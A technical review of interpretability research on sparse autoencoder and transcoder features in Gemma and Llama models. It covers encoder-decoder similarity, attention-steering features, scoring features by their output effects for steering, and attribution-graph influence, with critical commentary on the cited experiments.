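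The lower similarity in Llama may not come from Llama itself. The SAEs come from two separate public collections, and Llama's have 32,768 features while Gemma-2-9B's have 16,384. Neel Nanda reported a median similarity of only 0.5 for an earlier SAE in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, and concluded that the encoder and decoder do different things.

One reason for a difference is that an encoder may have to ignore overlapping features, as in the Texas and Oklahoma example. Feature absorption is another. Suppose "U.S. city" is the direction (1, 0) and "New York" is (0, 1), so that text about New York contains (1, 1). An SAE can represent both concepts with one active feature at a time:

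| Feature | Encoder | Decoder | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. city, except New York | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| New York | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.71 |

On text about New York, the first feature's input is 1 − 1 = 0, so it stays inactive, and the second feature writes the whole vector (1, 1). On text about another city, only the first feature is active. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but neither feature has the same encoder and decoder vectors. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, forcing the encoder and decoder to be the same removed absorption from a simple SAE.

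Initialization may matter too, because SAE training often starts with each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector, and some of that similarity may remain after training.

### Removing a feature

To test the writing-side lists, Liu and Deng set a feature to zero and measured how much the score of its top token changed. They sampled 100 token-coherent features from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama, and ran each on the text that activated it most. For comparison, they also set to zero another feature in the same layer. This second feature had failed all three criteria, was active on the same token and had a decoder vector of about the same length.

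Removing the coherent feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change in the token's score ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the coherent features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched features. The largest effect was in layer 40 of Gemma, close to the output, where few later layers can alter the effect.

The comparison is uneven. Removing a feature subtracts its activation times its decoder vector, and the researchers matched only the length of the vector. The coherent feature was at its strongest, while the matched feature only had to be active. If their activations were 50 and 5 and their decoder vectors were equally long, removing the coherent feature would subtract ten times as much. The token was also the coherent feature's top token, and there was no particular reason to expect the matched feature to affect it.

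The coherent features also had a much larger effect on the full set of next-token probabilities, which partly answers the second objection. But the token result uses the absolute size of the change, so a drop and a rise count equally. It is therefore stronger evidence that the features affect their tokens than that they promote them.

None of this tests the reading side. Setting the activation to zero overrides whatever the encoder computed, and the subtracted vector is the decoder's, so any encoder that gave the same activation would produce the same result. Testing a reading-side list would require changing the input and checking whether the listed tokens activate the feature. Liu and Deng acknowledge this limit, and on Llama they ran the token test only from layer 16 onwards, after its reading-side features had faded.

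### Features that steer the next layer's attention

Kamath and colleagues used single prompts to find features that help determine which tokens attention heads attend to. Liu and Deng searched the whole dictionary for such features.

They multiplied each decoder vector, after normalization, by the query and key matrices of every head in the next layer. This gives a query vector q and a key vector k for each feature, and a score for every pair:

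score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √(dimension of the head)

A softmax turns feature i's scores into a simulated division of its attention among all features in the dictionary. The researchers then looked for two roles:

- A query specialist gives more than 95% of its attention to ten features in at least one head. When active, it makes its position look for something specific.
- A key hub receives, in at least one head, an average of more than 25% of the attention of the ten features that attend to it most. When active, it makes its position attractive to later ones.

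| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

Llama's lower rates may partly reflect its larger dictionary, since each feature competes with twice as many others. But the larger dictionary is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Suppose ten keys have the same high score and all the others have the same low score. To receive 95% of the attention, the ten would have to score 10.3 higher than the rest among 16,384 features and 11.0 higher among 32,768. Lowering the threshold to 25% reduces the difference needed in Llama to 7.0, but still only 28.8% of its features pass. Liu and Deng also suggest that the larger dictionary may split one role among several features, each too weak to pass alone.

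The Gemma counts rise and fall every two layers, matching the model's alternation between attention to nearby text and to the full text. Llama doesn't alternate in this way, and its counts don't show the pattern. This suggests that the attention roles come from the model and not just from the SAE.

Removing a query specialist shifted the chosen head's attention more than removing a matched feature did in 93% to 100% of pairs. For key hubs, the figure was 88% to 98%. The matching had the same weakness as before. The absolute effect of removing a key hub was also small, typically changing the average attention from later positions by about 0.001, although that average includes many positions for which the hub may have been irrelevant.

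On average, token-coherent features in Gemma scored lower in these attention calculations than other features, though the two groups overlapped heavily. Llama's later layers were similar, but in its early layers, features that recognise input words could score higher than the rest, possibly because later positions have to attend to those words. A feature can therefore be an input feature and also affect attention, and a feature whose two token lists are meaningless may still have a precise function.

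### What changes with a transcoder

Training a residual stream SAE to reconstruct its input strongly encourages each feature's input and output sides to be similar. If the stream contains one unit of the Austin direction and a feature that detects it writes minus one unit, the reconstruction is off by two units, compared with one if the feature had stayed inactive.

MLP layers can do this with depletion neurons, which Gerstner and Schütze found in all three models that Liu and Deng studied. A transcoder feature can represent the removal of the Austin signal, whereas an SAE trained on the stream after the layer can only show that less of the signal remains.

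The choice of dictionary may also change the input side. When Dunefsky and colleagues compared SAEs with transcoders, 16 of the 38 interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the 41 interpretable transcoder features. An SAE on the MLP layer's input has to represent the current word because the word is in the residual stream, whereas a transcoder needs to represent it only if the MLP layer uses it. The samples are small and come from one layer, but they suggest that simple word detectors are more typical of SAEs.

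The effect of tied embeddings, by contrast, comes from the model, so it should appear with either dictionary. The same is probably true of the order in Llama, where features for input words come before features for output words, because the model has to process the text before it can predict what follows.

No published study seems to have measured the similarity between encoder and decoder in transcoders and SAEs trained on the same model. The closest comparisons measure something else:

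- *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model whose MLP outputs are, by construction, sums of a few known vectors. The transcoder's decoder vectors were closer to the true ones than those of an SAE trained on the MLP output, with an average cosine similarity about 53% higher. This tests how accurate the writing side is, not how it relates to the reading side.
- *DifFRACT* trained matched pairs of SAEs and transcoders on an image generator, with the same architecture and settings. The transcoders achieved a similar or slightly better balance between sparsity and error. The SAEs reconstructed the MLP output, so they were not residual stream SAEs either.

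Such a study would have to control how the transcoders are initialized. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, initializing the encoder vectors at neuron directions instead of random ones raised the share of features whose encoder roughly matched a neuron from 11% to 92%, while the transcoder reached the same loss. Two transcoders with the same loss can therefore have very different encoder vectors.

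The number of matches also depends on the similarity threshold. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts a transcoder feature as aligned with a neuron only if their similarity is above 0.9. It finds that 3.2% of features are aligned and 66% have a similarity below 0.3. These results are compatible with neuron features making up over half of all activations in late layers, because that figure is based on a looser threshold and counts how often features are active.

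Transcoders and SAEs can also be used together. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) uses one SAE to describe what each transcoder feature reads and another to describe what it writes. It compares the feature's encoder vector with the first SAE's decoder vectors, and the feature's decoder vector with the second SAE's encoder vectors. In the toy example, this would describe the transcoder feature as reading the SAE features "Texas" and "capital" and writing "Austin". The description is the same for every prompt and covers every connection the feature could make, so a separate step has to identify which ones the model used on a particular input.

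## Steering with autoencoder features: choosing by effect or by activation

An SAE has thousands of features, so steering a model towards a concept with one requires choosing which feature to raise. People usually choose a feature that activates on text about the concept. Arad and colleagues found that such features often do little to make the model write about the concept. They gave each feature an input score and an output score, and steering improved when they discarded features with low output scores.

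The experiments tested only SAEs trained on the residual stream. A low output score would be harder to interpret in an attribution graph, where a feature such as "Texas" can affect the answer through later features.

### Two scores from one list of tokens

Both scores use the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder vector promotes most through the unembedding.

The input score compares this list with the text that activates the feature. Arad and colleagues take 20 to 100 passages and record the token in each where the feature is most active:

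input score = recorded tokens that are on the list / all recorded tokens

One feature in layer 8 activates mostly on "primary" and has variants of that word at the top of its list. Its input score is 0.822, consistent with 37 matches among 45 recorded tokens.

The output score requires an intervention. The researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature's activation a by s times the strongest activation of any feature in the SAE:

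new activation = a + s · a_max

They set s to 10 and find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If r is its rank, p is its probability and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, then

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

A feature in layer 22 promotes variants of "hair" and has an output score of 0.808. For example, "hair" might rank 3,000th with a probability of 0.00002 before steering, and first with a probability of 0.808 after. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 2,560th would lose only 1% to the rank factor. P is therefore almost exactly 0.00002 without steering and 0.808 with it. The difference is 0.808, so the score is close to the probability of a single token.

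At a well-chosen strength, the "hair" feature made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at a higher strength the model only repeated "hair". The "primary" feature, with an output score of 0.000005, had no visible effect at low or medium strength. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text.

So the "primary" feature does affect the output. Its output score is near zero probably because "school" is not on its list.

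### Early and late layers

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in total. In the first half of each model, input scores tend to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reverses in the last third, and both scores are low in between.

The high input scores in early layers probably depend on Gemma's tied embeddings.

Few features score high on both. The researchers show this in a scatter plot, where most features lie close to one of the two axes, but they give no exact share. The exceptions, which they call hybrid features, behave much like "primary":

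| Top of the feature's list | What the model repeats or adds when steered |
|---|---|
| contact | lenses |
| Long | term |
| missions | statement |

"Lenses" is also on the first feature's list, further down, so the feature gets a fairly high output score. This feature and "primary" may differ in little more than whether the usual next word is on the list of 20.

To test this pattern, the researchers measured how often the generated token and the feature's top listed token occur together in ordinary text, compared with chance. Features with input scores of at least 0.1 tended to produce words that often accompany their top token, whatever their output scores. Features with high output scores and low input scores mostly produced the top token itself. Raising an input feature therefore seems to affect the model much as reading the word would, which differs from making the model say the word.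 A high output score does not always distinguish these two effects.

### How much filtering improves steering

In the first steering test, Arad and colleagues counted how many listed tokens appeared among 20 generated tokens, averaged over 50 neutral openings such as "She saw a". For each feature, they chose the steering strength that best balanced this count against fluency.

Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average from about 0.5–0.6 tokens per text to 1.1–1.4. Keeping random subsets of the same sizes made no significant difference. Some of the gain comes from using late layers, where the unfiltered average was already about 0.8. The test also favours the output score, because both measure whether the same listed tokens appear.

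AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. A language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 for whether it contains the concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three averages, so a feature that fails completely on one of them gets zero. Arad and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and 1,000 pairs of concepts and features from two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B:

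| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

LoRA and LoReFT train small additions to the model on examples of the concept. ReFT-r1 learns a direction that detects the concept and steers the model towards it. The difference in means is the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it.

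Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain from comparing their filtered features with AxBench's published SAE results. Their rerun without a filter also scored higher than those results, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or the judge's ratings vary. Compared with that rerun, filtering improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

At layer 31, the filtered SAE features beat the difference in means and ReFT-r1. At layer 20, they reach 87% of ReFT-r1's score. (The paper reports 90.7% of the best method's score, but that is the ratio to LoRA's score.) Prompting still scores about twice as high.

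The comparison with other methods also has a selection problem. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so discarding a feature also discards its concept. The filtered average therefore covers only the remaining concepts, while the other methods' averages cover all of them. A fair comparison would score every method on the remaining concepts or find a replacement for each discarded feature.

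AxBench also contains evidence against choosing features by activation. One variant used labelled examples to find the feature whose activation best separated text with the concept from text without it. This variant scored 0.186 and 0.143, almost the same as the unselected SAE features.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports a similar result with a different measure. It compared features whose activations correlated with a concept to features chosen by gradient attribution, which is the feature's activation times the gradient of a probe's score for the concept. In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2, steering with the features chosen by attribution generally changed the probe's score much more, at similar strengths. The paper notes that this is likely because gradients directly select for features that affect that score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*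 (2026) also finds, across several methods and tasks, that the features with the highest activation statistics are not the best set for steering. It suggests adding related features that may have split from the same concept.

### Descriptions from both sides

Choosing by effect also requires labels that describe the effect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates on text about business and competition and promotes the concept of war. Neither description is enough by itself, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

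The study compares three sources of evidence that a language model can use to write a description:

- MaxAct uses the passages that activate the feature most.
- VocabProj uses the tokens that the feature's vector promotes and suppresses most through the unembedding.
- TokenChange raises the feature on 32 random prompts and uses the tokens whose scores change most on average.

The last two methods are output-centric, but only TokenChange uses an intervention, so it can include effects that pass through later layers. The researchers also combined the methods, either by giving the language model all the evidence at once or by joining the finished descriptions.

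Each description then had to pass two tests. For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the second five. For the output test, the researchers generated text while amplifying the feature, and did the same for each of two random features. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

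Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran these tests on SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 small, and on neurons from the instruction-tuned Llama. On the Llama neurons, MaxAct passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. On Gemma's residual stream features, the order was reversed in the output test, which MaxAct passed 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange.

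Combinations of all three methods consistently beat the single methods on both tests. For Gemma, the gain over the next best method was 6% to 10%. The only exception was the input test for Llama neurons, where a more elaborate version of MaxAct did better.

To find out why combining helps, the researchers compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions for 100 Gemma features by hand:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
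|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Each covers a different aspect, and they make sense together | 23% |
| The output description is a more general version of the input description | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

The second source adds little for the 41% with similar descriptions, but for the next two groups it supplies something the first leaves out, like "war" in the example. These shares do not apply to features in general, because the sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests.

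Some of the improvement may also come from the combined descriptions being longer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description makes the language model more likely to write a sentence with at least one activating token. One such token can be enough because their input test uses the strongest activation in each sentence.

Output descriptions can also help find what activates a feature. Some SAE features appear to be dead, meaning no text in a large dataset activates them. The researchers took 1,850 of these from Gemma and built prompts from the tokens and descriptions that VocabProj and TokenChange produced. These prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features but only 9.1% of the features from SAEs on MLP layers. In many successful cases, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker followed by one token.

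Liu and Deng's removals did not test the reading side of features. This experiment partly does, because the researchers changed the input and measured the activation. The results suggest that what activates a residual stream feature is often related to what it promotes, though any activation on any of about 1,600 prompts counted as a success. For SAEs on MLP layers, what a feature promotes was a much poorer guide to what activates it.

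### Low scores and indirect effects

The output score already includes some indirect effects, because the rest of the model runs after the intervention. But it counts only tokens that the feature promotes directly, which excludes much of what a feature like "Texas" does.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, "say Austin" became active only when "Texas" and "say a capital" both contributed. The prompt "In my experience," has nothing to do with capitals, so a moderate increase in "Texas" would not activate "say Austin". A strong enough increase might, but the output score would still not count the rise in "Austin" unless it were among the 20 words that "Texas" promotes directly. The score for "Texas" could therefore be close to zero, even though replacing the feature with "California" changes the answer to Sacramento.

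Likewise, planned-word features such as "rabbit" affect a later word, and the output score measures only the next token.

Discarding such a feature may be reasonable if the goal is to generate text about Texas, but it would be a mistake if the goal is to change which capital the model outputs. A low output score shows only that the feature does not make the model produce the feature's listed words after a neutral prompt. The feature may still affect the output in other contexts.

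### Influence over several steps

Attribution graphs provide a measure that includes these indirect paths. Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge weight with its absolute value and scale the edges so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A contains paths of one edge, A² paths of two edges, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights. If the graph has several output tokens, a feature's influence on the output is the average of its influence on each token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

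Suppose "Austin" is the only output token. It gets 75% of its input from "say Austin", 20% from "say a capital" and 5% directly from "Texas". "Say Austin" gets 60% of its input from "Texas" and 40% from "say a capital".

| Feature | Direct edge to "Austin" | Through "say Austin" | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "say Austin" | 0.75 | – | 0.75 |
| "say a capital" | 0.20 | 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 0.50 |
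| "Texas" | 0.05 | 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 | 0.50 |

The direct edge from "Texas" is only a fifteenth as strong as the one from "say Austin", but its influence is two-thirds as large.

Besides testing effects on later features, Ameisen and colleagues tested whether a feature's influence predicts its effect on the output. They again switched off every feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of this change best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the output and then its activation.

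The poor result for activation supports Arad and colleagues' argument with a different dictionary and a different test. Direct edges also predict the effect less well than influence does, because they leave out the intermediate steps that carry part of it. Arad and colleagues' scores do not measure the contribution of these steps.

Influence is a limited guide to steering. It uses absolute values, so a feature that suppresses "Austin" can score as high as one that promotes it, and two paths with opposite effects add up instead of cancelling. It also leaves out effects on attention patterns, which the test kept frozen.

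Suppressing a feature on the prompt that produced the graph also differs from amplifying it on new text. The "Texas" feature may have high influence on the question about Dallas and none on a recipe. Influence can identify which features to suppress on that prompt, but a researcher who wants a feature that steers text in general has to test it on others.

### Choosing features from a graph

In an image generator given the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", *DifFRACT* separates two groups of five features. The concept features are active on "baseball bat". The context features are active on related words such as "batter" and "glove", and they are the strongest sources for the main concept feature among features not active on "baseball bat". Ranking features by their activation on "baseball bat" would find the concept features but miss the context features. The researchers chose both groups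 from a single graph and then used them on other prompts. Measuring a feature's influence on one prompt can't replace testing it on others.

*CRaFT* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. To find features involved in refusals, it ranks CLT features by the size of their effects along the paths of a graph.

A graph can also trace the effects of steering. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does this to explain how a model detects a concept that researchers have injected. For each SAE feature in a later layer, it combines how much the feature changes as steering gets stronger with how much the model's decision changes with the feature, both measured as derivatives. A later feature is important if steering changes it and it in turn changes the decision. If we steered "Texas" on the Dallas prompt, such a graph could show whether the effect passes through "say Austin".

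### Steering with transcoder features

Researchers can also train a transcoder specifically for steering. *STR* (2026) replaces one MLP layer with a transcoder trained so that steering at that layer affects other specified behaviours less. This worked with three steering methods and three models, and the protection extended to safety datasets not used in training.

A more direct comparison of dictionaries comes from Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. Their own method, S2S, reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts the stream after that layer. Training has two phases:

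1. Each layer's dictionary learns to predict the next state of the stream, with 64 features active at a time.
2. Starting from the last layer and working backwards, each dictionary learns to predict which features will be active in the next layer's dictionary, and how strongly. Only 32 features are now active at a time.

The last layer's dictionary has no later dictionary to predict, so both phases train it to reproduce the model's output probabilities. The second phase passes this training signal back through the layers, one dictionary at a time.

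Kaneko and colleagues choose steering features by activation. For each feature, they subtract its average activation on negative examples from its average on positive ones. A feature that averages 3 on positive sentences and 1 on negative sentences has a difference of 2. They multiply each difference by a common strength and add the result to that feature's activation, doing this in every layer.

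They tested sentiment with a classifier that rated 50-token continuations, and truthfulness with multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. To compare the dictionaries fairly, they set each one's strength so that steering changed the output probabilities by the same amount. These are some of the gains, where e2e-SAE is an SAE trained to preserve the model's output:

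| Dictionary | GPT-2 Large, sentiment | GPT-2 Large, truthfulness | Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.146 | 0.293 | 0.161 | 0.331 |
| Transcoder | 0.155 | 0.332 | 0.167 | 0.374 |
| CLT | 0.170 | 0.391 | 0.181 | 0.434 |
| e2e-SAE | 0.174 | 0.432 | 0.193 | 0.471 |
| S2S | 0.197 | 0.498 | 0.213 | 0.550 |

Across eight models, S2S did best in 15 of 16 comparisons, and its lead over every other method was statistically significant in 12 of them. It fell short only on sentiment in Pythia-160M, where it scored 0.152 and the e2e-SAE scored 0.158.

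The ranking is easier to interpret than the size of the truthfulness gains. If 0.550 means an absolute increase in accuracy, a small model improved by 55 percentage points, which would be surprisingly large.

The "Transcoder" row also needs careful reading, because its transcoder predicts the whole residual stream after the next layer instead of an MLP layer's output. Most of the stream carries over from one layer to the next, so this transcoder's features are more likely to write what they read than the transcoder features in attribution graphs are. The transcoder's advantage over SAEs also depends on which SAE it is compared with. On GPT-2 Large, an SAE that keeps a fixed number of features active scored 0.162 on sentiment and 0.352 on truthfulness, ahead of the transcoder on both.

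The CLT predicts MLP outputs, and it beat both the SAE and the transcoder. But steering a CLT in every layer may count some effects twice. Matching the total change in the output limits any double counting but does not eliminate it.

In a second experiment, Kaneko and colleagues measured how much the output changed when they removed a layer's most active features. For Gemma-2-2B, the average effect was 0.100 with the SAE, 0.142 with the transcoder, 0.172 with the CLT and 0.251 with S2S. How well activation predicts effect therefore seems to depend partly on how researchers train the dictionary. This is evidence that the gap between detecting a concept and producing it is not a fixed property of the model.

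The study by Kaneko and colleagues does not refute Arad and colleagues, because it has no version that chooses features by their effects. Arad and colleagues also raise one feature in one layer, whereas Kaneko and colleagues change many features in every layer, so early detectors and late "say" features can change together. Their results can't show which kind produced the gain. Applying an output-score filter to the S2S features, or steering the early and late layers separately, would test which kind did.

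Kaneko and colleagues also traced features from layer to layer using the virtual weights between adjacent layers. In GPT-2 Large, a feature for praise such as "excellent performance" had a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. A language model judged that 72% of 50 sampled features had the same meaning as their strongest successor, compared with 48% for the e2e-SAE. Most of these links therefore resemble the chain of repeated Copenhagen features more than the step from "Texas" to "say Austin", where the meaning changes.
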